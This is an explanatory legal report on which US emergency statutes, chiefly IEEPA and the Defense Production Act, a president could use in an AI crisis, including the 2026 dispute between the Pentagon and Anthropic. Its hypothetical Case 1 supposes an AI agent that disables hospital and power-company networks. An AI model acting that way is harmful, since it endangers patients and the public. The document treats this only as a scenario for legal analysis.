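# Emergency powers a US president could use after an AI crisis

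## What emergency powers are, and the three uses compared here

In United States law, emergency powers are authorities that a statute gives the president for use in a crisis. They let the executive branch skip steps that ordinary law requires, such as public comment or a vote in Congress, or do things that ordinary law forbids. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) traces these powers mainly to Congress. In many other countries, the constitution provides emergency powers, and a head of state who declares an emergency may suspend some or all constitutional rights.

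Presidents also claim an inherent power, under Article II of the Constitution, to protect the country from immediate threats. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. A president who wanted to take over a data center or switch off an AI model would therefore look first for a statute that allows it.

Congress wrote most of the candidate statutes for wars, shortages and foreign threats, so applying them to AI requires reading them somewhat broadly. The government would most want to control frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), their weights (the numbers learned in training) and compute (the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models). Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it. The difference between weights and compute matters in a crisis because a thief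 can copy weights without removing the original, while a data center stays in place and needs electricity.

### Declarations, findings and standing powers

The president can use some powers only after declaring a national emergency. The most heavily used law granting such powers is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat behind the declaration must come wholly or substantially from abroad.

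Other powers require only a finding, a formal determination by the president or another official that certain facts hold. Title III of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government subsidize industrial capacity, lend to manufacturers and promise to buy what they make. The president must first determine that the product is essential to the national defense and that Title III is the cheapest and quickest way to get it. President Biden made such a determination in March 2023 for printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

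Standing powers are available at any time. Export controls are the main example. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for a given export. On August 26, 2022, the department sent one to the chip designer Nvidia covering certain chips bound for China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, without a declaration or public comment.

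These groups overlap, because declaring an emergency can strengthen a power that doesn't require one. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that a declared emergency lets the president waive the Defense Production Act's limits on directing investment in domestic industry. The waiver's only condition is that a national emergency exists. President Trump used his 2025 energy emergency to invoke it.

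### How a president declares an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after noticing that four old emergencies had never ended, including a bank closure from the Great Depression. The act sets a procedure but does not define a national emergency, so in practice an emergency exists when the president declares one.

The president's main formal duty is to specify the provisions under which officials will act. Nobody may exercise an emergency power until the president does so, according to the official text on GovInfo, the government's document archive. The president can name the provisions in the declaration itself or in later executive orders, which are published in the Federal Register and sent to Congress. According to *President Trump is testing the limits of emergency powers — again* (Domonoske, 2025), the January 2025 energy declaration cited powers over military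 construction and the emergency provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, then told agencies to look for other powers. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. In practice, Congress can end one sooner only with enough votes to override a veto.

The procedure for declaring an emergency has no hearing, waiting period or standard of proof, so a president could declare an AI emergency on the day of an incident and invoke further statutes the following week.

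Naming the statute lets judges check the president's action against it. Domonoske reports that courts have been reluctant to question whether an emergency exists, but more willing to ask whether the cited law permits what the president did. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's cancellation of student debt, and in February 2026 Trump's global tariffs, because the laws cited did not permit them. Courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. A federal appeals court relied on it when it blocked Biden's vaccination requirement for employees of federal contractors. An order halting a leading AI company's main product could easily face the same objection.

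The number of powers that a declaration makes available depends on what one counts. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018), the standard inventory, lists 137 provisions that the president can activate alone and 13 more that need Congress to act. Presidents have never used most of them. Diamond counts nearly 100 that have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself. Goitein told Domonoske that the powers include shutting down communications facilities, controlling domestic transportation and freezing Americans' assets.

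Declarations have also become more frequent. A New York Times analysis, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, found an average of about seven per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. The Brennan Center's running list had reached 91 by June 2026, including eleven Trump made between January 20, 2025, and January 29, 2026. Another followed on August 26, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which concerns the high-voltage grid and invokes IEEPA. Most declarations since 1976 have relied on that act, largely to impose sanctions. According to Diamond, the new development is the growth in emergency orders that rely on other laws and serve domestic policy. Trump issued roughly as many of those in one year as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency.

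Emergency declarations are now fairly ordinary, and some existing ones would be useful in an AI crisis. A 2015 emergency covers malicious cyber activity directed from abroad. Another, from August 2023, covers the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI. A president could build on either without declaring a new emergency.

The president signs the order, but departments carry it out:

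- Commerce runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers the rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act.
- Treasury handles sanctions and the restrictions on American investment in foreign AI.
- Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, oversees Title III funding and buys AI systems itself.
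- Energy guards nuclear weapons information and has a large part in keeping the grid running.

### Sorting the powers by use

A government facing an AI crisis might want to do three different things. It might restrain US developers, for instance by stopping a training run or pulling a model from service. It might accelerate AI development by taking or expanding AI capacity for the state, which could mean claiming compute, paying for new data centers, or having its own orders filled first. Or it might punish a foreign company by freezing its assets or cutting off its supply of chips. On a quick reading, the same statute can seem to suit all three.

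Three tests determine which use an emergency power fits: whom it binds, what it can order, and what facts it requires. A power must pass all three to fit a use. IEEPA belongs mainly under punishing abroad because it requires a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the transaction. It can restrain Americans as well as foreigners, for example by prohibiting a US company from completing a deal, but that breadth is of little help when an incident involves neither a foreign threat nor a foreign interest.

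Some powers fit more than one use, and past practice is then the best guide to classifying them. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its contracts first and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. One could read the power to allocate as permission to ration chips to developers who meet safety conditions. In the COVID-19 pandemic, though, the government used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made, and did not use the allocation power. Title I is primarily a tool for acceleration, and restraint is a possible but contested second use.

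### Three hypothetical crises

In Case 1, the domestic accident, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) disables hospital and power-company networks. A US developer runs the agent, and no foreign government or group is involved. This case creates pressure to use emergency powers for restraint. Hospitals and power companies count as critical infrastructure, and the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting and restoring such infrastructure. IEEPA requires a foreign source, which this case lacks, at least on any straightforward view of the facts.

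In Case 2, a foreign intelligence service steals a US model's weights and uses the model to attack American infrastructure. This case is the closest to what Congress had in mind. One section of IEEPA provides for blocking, or freezing, the property of foreigners who steal American technology through cyberspace. But sanctions will not bring the weights back, and the government may also want to impose security rules on the company that lost them and claim compute for its own defense.

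In Case 3, the foreign lead, nothing has happened yet. The president has intelligence reports that a rival state is about to overtake US laboratories, and wants to speed up American work or slow down the rival's. There is precedent for declaring an emergency based on a forecast. The 2023 declaration on sensitive technologies rested on rivals' advances, and the 2025 energy declaration rested largely on shortages that data centers and factories might cause in future. In this case, it is therefore easier to justify declaring an emergency than to determine what the president could then order, and from whom.

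### What the 2024 surveys found

Two surveys from 2024 searched existing law for powers over AI. One, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, defined oversight as a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. LawAI concluded that existing law could not support a full system of this kind. It ranked the powers that could support part of one by likely usefulness and estimated how likely the government was to use each.

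| Authority | What it offers | LawAI's estimate for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority orders, subsidies, demands for information | Already in use for tracking; reasonably likely to serve again |
| Export controls | Licenses for sending chips, software or know-how to foreigners | In use for chips; new uses likely |
| IEEPA | Control of dealings with foreigners | In use, for identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
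| Conditions on federal money | Safety terms in contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission suits and industry studies | Unlikely for licensing; somewhat likely for tracking |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closure or seizure of certain electronic devices | Unlikely |
| Foreign investment review | Power to block foreign stakes in US companies | Unlikely to reach models directly; useful in support |
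| Atomic Energy Act | Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely |
| Copyright and antitrust law | Court orders over training data; leeway for pacts between developers | Unlikely to serve directly |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Court orders and security rules against aid to weapon makers | Unlikely |

LawAI called the first five powers promising and the rest less so. Most of the weaker ones would apply only if courts interpreted them in a way that no court has yet. Section 606(c), for example, covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and can serve as navigational aids. That might just describe a data center, but LawAI doubted that judges would agree. It did not estimate any power's chances in court, since too much would depend on how the government used it.

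The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worked with the group Governing for Impact and listed options without ranking them. Its paper *The White House* does single out the Defense Production Act's power to demand records and inspect premises as perhaps the government's best chance to see inside certain models. The Center was also less cautious than LawAI about section 606(c), whose reach it called quite broad, covering even smartphones. It also described a power to accelerate, which LawAI's focus on licensing left out. In an emergency, agencies may award contracts without competition to keep a supplier available or to mobilize industry.

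The Center's most practical suggestion was that the National Security Council list the AI scenarios that would count as emergencies, decide in advance which statutes fit each, and get the Justice Department's opinion on whether the plans were lawful. Congress and the public would see the result where possible. The suggestion was modeled on the National Response Plan, which the government drew up after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

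Both surveys need some adjustment to be useful in a crisis. LawAI looked for powers that could support a lasting licensing system, but a president with hospitals offline has other priorities. A consumer protection suit may be a sound way to change a company's habits over several years, but it will not stop an AI agent immediately. A power to close facilities is a poor basis for licensing but suits an emergency, if the courts would uphold its use. The politics have also changed. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had created the reporting duty that put the Defense Production Act at the top of the table.

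LawAI also thought the boldest uses of the Defense Production Act were unlikely because recent administrations had been cautious with it. The government has since become less cautious. In 2026 it threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and then used export controls to force two of the company's models offline.

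## Defense Production Act orders: priority, compelled contracts and allocation

The threat against Anthropic drew on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give orders to private companies. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511) grants three powers. The president may put the government's contracts ahead of a company's other work. To secure that priority, the president may require any company capable of the work to accept the contract. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

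The president can use all three powers after judging that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title I does not require a declared emergency, though a House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would add a similar condition. The powers are temporary, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set their next expiry date as December 11, 2026.

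### What counts as national defense

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "national defense" means programs for military and energy production or construction, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. Critical infrastructure includes physical and computer systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, including the economy and public health.

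The act's other definitions can fairly easily be read to cover AI. Materials include components and products, and therefore chips. Facilities include nearly every kind of building except farms, places of worship and private homes, so a data center qualifies. Services include work needed to develop a "critical technology item", and a critical technology is any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. A president could strengthen the case that Title I covers frontier models by making such a designation.

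The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so an order could bind an AI company but would not stop its researchers from resigning. Provisions printed with the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* forbid wage and price controls without a joint resolution of Congress. They also bar officials from forcing a private person to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a designee of cabinet rank, authorizes it. Congress wrote no similar safeguard for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

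### Putting government orders first

Priority is the power the government uses routinely. Havens (2023), in *The DPA*, cites an estimate that the Defense Department places about 300,000 orders a year for military equipment under the act. The president has delegated authority over industrial resources to the Commerce Department, which lets Defense and other agencies attach priority ratings to orders for approved programs.

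Commerce Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations create two priority ratings. A "DO" order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a "DX" order goes ahead of both. Every rated order must include its rating, an authorized signature, a statement that it serves the national defense, and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count). A company filling a rated order must also place rated orders for the supplies it needs to fill it, such as semiconductors, and its suppliers must do the same.

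The company must accept the order and fill it on time, even if commercial customers have to wait. It may not charge the government more than it would for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. Normally it has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. For emergency preparedness orders, the government can shorten the deadline to six hours after a hazard has struck, or twelve hours when one is imminent, so a company could have to answer on the first day of an AI crisis.

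A company that can't meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage, but a clash with commercial work is not an acceptable reason. Section 700.13 of the rules also lets a company choose to refuse when:

- the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
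- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself;
- filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the act.

Commerce can override any of these grounds for refusal. Until it does, they give AI developers more room to refuse orders than the statute alone suggests. For example, a developer could plausibly refuse to hand over an unreleased model that only its own staff use, because the company has never sold it to anyone.

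Willfully disobeying a Defense Production Act order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine has not changed since 1950 and would be negligible for Anthropic, which Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described as a $380 billion company. Prison for an executive would be more serious. The government can also seek a court injunction, as FEMA's version of the rules states (eCFR, *Violations, penalties, and remedies*). A company that defied the injunction could be held in contempt of court.

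### Allocating scarce goods

Allocation goes further than priority because the government need not buy anything. The Commerce Department rule *Types of allocation orders* (eCFR) lists three kinds. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to do something or refrain from it, for example by stopping production of an item or prohibiting the use of a facility.

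The government used this power most heavily during the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian manufacturers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). In 1953 Congress kept the power for defense production but largely ended it for the civilian market. Since then, the president has been able to control the general distribution of a material to civilians only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

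Presidents have met these conditions on paper with little difficulty. On March 18, 2020, Trump found in a single sentence that the medical resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met both. In April he made the same finding for meat and poultry, and in 2022 Biden made it for the ingredients of infant formula. Because developers are competing for every available AI chip, a president could probably write a more convincing finding for chips than some of these.

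The findings requirement also has a gap, because Congress applied it only to controlling the distribution of "any material", while the allocation power covers services and facilities too. A government lawyer could argue that chips in a warehouse are a material but rented time on the same chips is a service, so the president could allocate that time without any finding of scarcity. The lawyer could also argue that an order to a single company needs no findings, since it would hardly control the "general distribution" of anything.

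During the pandemic, the government used the priority power to order ventilators from General Motors and masks from 3M. Accounts differ on whether it also used allocation. LawAI concluded that nobody had used allocation since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein and Havens both count some of the pandemic measures as allocation. Havens also reports a Trump directive that stopped exports of protective equipment. That looks like allocation in the ordinary sense, because it steered goods to American users without the government buying them. It is therefore safer to say that allocation has been rare since the Cold War.

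The Defense Production Act also restricts hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than the "reasonable demands" of business require. In March 2020, Trump delegated the power to designate medical supplies. A president could designate advanced chips in the same way, but a developer could easily argue that its business reasonably demands enough chips to complete a training run.

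### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's usage policy as part of its contract with the company. The two later disagreed over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that conflicted with those limits. It required that, within 180 days, every Defense Department AI contract permit "any lawful use."

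On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday evening to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, he threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop working with it, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt Claude for military purposes. Hegseth brought the department's top lawyer and several of its most senior officials with him.

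Both sides had reason to avoid a break. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's most sensitive systems, and US forces had used it in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A defense official told Axios before the meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Anthropic offered to adapt other parts of its policy, and Amodei argued that the two limits had never obstructed anyone in the field. Hegseth replied that no company could dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions.

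Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected the next day. They warned that using the act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support on which it depends, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that support would put the act at risk, because Congress often has to renew it.

The deadline passed without an order. Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon chose the other penalty, designating the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two penalties contradicted each other. An order under the act would have treated Claude as so important to the national defense that the government had to compel its supply, while the designation treated it as a hazard to be removed. The Pentagon's reason for dropping the act has to be inferred, but once it decided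 it could do without Claude, it had little reason to force Anthropic to provide it.

The Pentagon was also arranging replacements. Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed a contract to bring its Grok model into classified systems, and the Pentagon was hurrying its talks with OpenAI and Google. A formal order would probably have led to a court case within days. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The government would then have had to defend one of its least tested powers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has noted that the mere availability of such a power can be enough to persuade a company to cooperate, though it did not persuade Anthropic.

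### Claude without contractual limits

The Pentagon never issued an order, so the legal questions remain open, and another president could face them in a real crisis. Rozenshtein asks whether the act can compel a company to supply something it does not make, and whether the government is demanding a new product or an existing one on new terms. The answers depend on what the government wants. It might want Claude as it is, without the contractual limits, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer resists the forbidden uses. The official who briefed Axios described the more drastic version, a model adapted to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, but Rozenshtein thought the contract terms were the more likely target.

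Baker reads the law narrowly on whether it can compel a company to make a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that a company must accept contracts even for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker answers that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The wording gives him some support. Congress authorized compelled acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to move an order up the queue at a company already in that business. Commerce Department rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The major questions doctrine would also favor the narrow reading in court.

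The government's best reply is that Congress let the president choose "any person he finds to be capable" of the work, whether or not that person usually sells it. General Motors was not a ventilator company when it was ordered to make ventilators in March 2020. Because it complied, the episode shows how the executive branch reads the law, but not whether a court would agree. On the major questions doctrine, the government could add that Congress wrote this act to direct private industry, so the act plainly allows some compulsion.

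If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contractual limits, it could try to avoid Baker's objection by arguing that this would change the contract but not the model's weights or abilities. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a Claude without them. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

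Commerce's rules favor Anthropic more than that suggests. Under the priority power, the company could refuse a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and the Pentagon had already signed a contract containing the terms it now disliked. Commerce could override the refusal, but Hegseth could not. Under the allocation power, the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* forbids a company to impose terms that differ from those it used before the order. That would stop Anthropic from adding new limits in retaliation, but it does not obviously require the company to give up its old ones and, if anything, makes them the baseline.

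Calling this allocation is also somewhat awkward, because it differs from rationing a scarce material like copper. The Pentagon already had sufficient access to Claude, and no civilian customer was standing in its way. The government could still argue that the statute's language about conditions is broader than any regulation, and that the president can have the regulation changed. A court might accept this argument.

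### Forced retraining

The government's position would be weaker if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude, because a model with different behavior looks much more like a new product. Baker's reading would then apply fully, and Anthropic could also invoke its right under the rules to reject an order for a service it does not perform. Anthropic trains models mainly to sell access to them, and customers who buy access are not buying a training service.

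The government would cite the act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. If the president designated frontier AI a critical technology, retraining Claude would arguably be a service the act explicitly covers. The government could also point out that Anthropic had already supplied software tailored to sensitive government uses. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that this tailoring would help Anthropic, since the act exists to speed up deliveries of commercially available goods. But the tailoring could also show that customizing models for the government is work the company already does.

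The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, concluding that the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. Anthropic could argue that it, too, was being forced to build something that defeats a protection it had deliberately designed.

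The government can respond that the All Writs Act fills procedural gaps and contains no power to compel production, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants one. This difference overcomes much of the New York judge's reasoning, but it does not settle how far the express power goes. A court could accept that Congress authorized compelled production and still doubt that Congress meant to let officials redesign a product over its maker's objection.

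Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, forcing the company to train its model not to object to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

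The government would probably reply that it was ordering a tool for its own use and that Anthropic remained free to say whatever it liked. Nobody reading a model's output inside a classified system would mistake it for a statement by the company. This seems a fairly strong answer for a separate military version of Claude, but it would be much weaker if the order changed the model Anthropic offers to the public. Nobody can predict with much confidence how a court would rule, because the law on whether training a model counts as speech is unsettled.

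### A worked example: a rated order for compute

Title I applies more naturally to compute than to a model's values. Suppose a cloud company has a data center with 100,000 AI chips. One developer rents 60,000 of them for a training run, other businesses rent 35,000, and 5,000 are idle. The training run needs 5.4 million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip working for a day), so it should finish in 90 days.

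After an attack on hospitals, the government wants to use an AI model to search hospital software for weaknesses. The job needs 1.8 million chip-days, which would take 360 days on the idle chips alone. The government places a rated order for 30 percent of the data center, or 30,000 chips, for 60 days, starting on the first day of the training run. The cloud company rents out chips, so it cannot refuse the order by saying it doesn't offer the service, and it has as little as six hours to respond.

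It fills the order with the 5,000 idle chips and 25,000 from its unrated customers. The rules put those customers behind the government but do not tell the company how to divide the loss among them. Its choice makes a large difference to the developer:

| How the cloud company finds the other 25,000 chips | Chips left for training during the order | Training run ends |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rated order | 60,000 | Day 90 |
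| Cuts all unrated customers in proportion | About 44,200 | Day 106 |
| Takes them all from the training run | 35,000 | Day 115 |
| Same, but the run cannot work on so few chips and pauses | 0 in use | Day 150 |

The government's project finishes in 60 days instead of 360, and the commercial run loses between 16 and 60 days. The middle rows assume training slows in proportion to the chips removed. That assumption is optimistic, because a large run depends on thousands of chips working closely together and engineers may need time to reorganize it.

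The rules limit how far the government could exploit this effect. It may not use a rated order to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than necessary. If the hospital project could wait 120 days, the order could cover only 15,000 chips. An official who inflated the order to deprive a rival project of chips, or to slow a developer the government considered reckless, would break the rules, although the developer might struggle to prove it.

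A developer that owned the data center and had rented none of it to others for two years could refuse the order because the capacity was for its own use. If it had rented out 8 percent, it would have to accept rated orders up to that share, which would give the government 8,000 chips, and the hospital project would take 225 days. Unless Commerce overrides this own-use exception, priority orders would work much better on cloud companies than on a laboratory with its own machines.

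### Could allocation stop a training run?

In the example, the training run slows because someone else needs the chips. A president worried about the model itself would want to stop the run even if the chips then sat unused. Commerce's rule on directives seems to allow this, since it lists stopping production and prohibiting the use of facilities. The statute's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and under Defense Production Act Committee guidance cited by LawAI, cyberattacks are a proper reason to use Title I. Officials could rely on all three to order a developer to switch off a cluster.

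The word "allocate" makes it hard to use this power for a safety order that would take chips from a developer without giving them to anyone else. To allocate something is to distribute it among possible users, as in the Korean War, when civilian factories went without copper because the military needed it. The scarcity findings also fit a safety order badly, because they concern whether the defense program needs the material, and a president who wants the chips switched off does not need them. Commerce cannot fix this through its own rules, because a regulation cannot give the president a power that the statute does not.

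A less direct route would be to ration chips to developers who meet safety conditions. This would at least distribute something, and the statute allows conditions. LawAI added a variant in which Commerce orders developers who fail the conditions to prioritize other work, but called either approach an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. An order that moved the chips to a real defense project for a limited time would be easier to defend legally, and it would stop the training run just as effectively while it lasted.

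A bare order to stop would therefore be unlikely to survive a full court case, at least where nothing has yet gone wrong. It might still work for a while, because the company would risk prosecution by disobeying and would probably comply until a judge intervened. Even a few days could be valuable to the government in an emergency, which is a reason to expect a president to try it.

### Title I in the three crises

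In Case 1, the domestic accident, Title I suits the repair work. Restoring hospital and power networks counts as national defense, even without foreign involvement. Within hours the government could place rated orders with security firms, equipment makers and the developer itself. Using Title I to stop the agent is harder. A directive to shut down the machines running it would be more closely connected to protecting infrastructure than a halt to a future training run, and judges might be reluctant to lift it while hospitals were offline. But the objection about the meaning of "allocate" would remain. The developer would probably switch the agent off voluntarily, so the legal question would matter most if it denied that its agent was responsible.

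In Case 2, the foreign attack, the government could use Title I to claim compute for its cyber defenses and get priority access to the best available models, including the one whose weights the foreign service stole. It could also try to attach security requirements to any chips it allocated to the developer. Title I would not help against the thieves, because they are beyond the reach of Commerce's orders and a priority rating can't recover copied weights.

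Title I works best in Case 3, the foreign lead. The president would not have to wait for an attack, because the law requires only a judgment about promoting the national defense, and the act is meant to speed up military programs. Rated orders could bring chips and networking equipment to a government AI project ahead of commercial buyers. Construction is somewhat slower to arrange, because a contractor needs specific authority to use ratings for equipment that will expand its own plant.

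But a priority order changes who gets chips first without increasing the supply. If the US laboratories that the rival is about to overtake are also the main users of American compute, every chip that goes to a government project may come from one of them. The order could then slow the companies whose lead it was meant to protect, unless they were also doing the government's work.

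## The rest of the Defense Production Act: reporting, industry agreements, funding and expiry

The Defense Production Act's other powers are milder than Title I. They let the government demand information, sponsor agreements between competitors and pay companies to build capacity. Most of the act will soon expire unless Congress extends it.

### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the act, which expressly includes studying how well American industry can support the national defense. Refusing to comply carries the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

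The Commerce Department has long used this power to conduct mandatory surveys of particular industries. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on a typical subject, the obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

President Biden applied the power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Their developers had to tell Commerce about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how the company protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing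 power.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and the like), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as the data center in the rated-order example had. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 11.6 days (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds), or in 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. It would pass the biological threshold within an hour at either speed.

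In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun collecting the information. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule, which it never finalized. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that this was disguised regulation. Congress had written the act to get things made for the national defense, and the president was using it to supervise the safety of commercial products the government had not ordered. Section 705 also exists to help officials administer the rest of the act, so critics could fairly ask what purpose the reports served under the act if the government had no plan to buy, allocate or subsidize frontier models.

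The defense of the reporting requirement relied on the Act's clause about industry studies, on the grounds that the government can't judge whether the AI industry can support the national defense without knowing who is building the most capable models, how much compute they have and whether a foreign spy could steal the weights. Commerce added that the military needs to know whether the models it may come to depend on are safe and reliable. The requirement also left developers free to build and release what they liked.

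The defense seems stronger for some parts of the order than for others. Questions about computing clusters and the security of model weights are much like those in an ordinary industrial survey. Test results on whether a chatbot helps amateurs make pathogens have less to do with what industry can supply, although a court might have accepted them as evidence of reliability. A permanent duty to report every quarter was also harder to call a "study" than a single questionnaire would have been.

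No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could restore the reporting duty with a new order. The government's 2026 reviews of new models rely on voluntary cooperation instead.

Section 705 also lets the government subpoena a single company, so it would not need a general rule in a crisis. In Case 1, the domestic accident, officials could demand the agent's activity logs and question the engineers under oath. The legal basis would be stronger than in 2023 if the government was also placing rated orders to repair the hospitals, since it would need the logs to know what to order. In Case 2, the foreign attack, officials could ask how the thieves got in and which version of the weights they took. In Case 3, the foreign lead, they could survey chip stocks to find compute to obtain through rated orders. The information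 could help the government restrain or accelerate AI, but section 705 authorizes neither, so a developer that answered truthfully could keep its agent running.

### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on how much to produce or when to release it. Section 708 of the act offers some protection to companies that make such an agreement under government sponsorship. The process has several steps:

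1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The president usually delegates the work to a Senate-confirmed official, who must consult the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies. The attorney general must approve the approach.
3. The official chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, with the Justice Department and the commission present. The public normally gets seven days' notice of each meeting.
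4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition, including having no agreement at all, could reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for companies that choose to join, and lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

A company sued under antitrust law can defend itself by proving that it acted within the approved agreement and followed the rules. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company's purpose was to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also offers a defense against customers who sue for breach of contract, if actions taken under the agreement during an emergency were the main cause of the breach.

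The first step can be quick. On June 11, 2026, Trump wrote to Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Those are almost exactly the words section 708 requires. The later steps are slower. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, but FEMA's agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies did not take effect until August 17, nearly five months later. FEMA already had rules for such agreements, and an agency without them would have to write some first.

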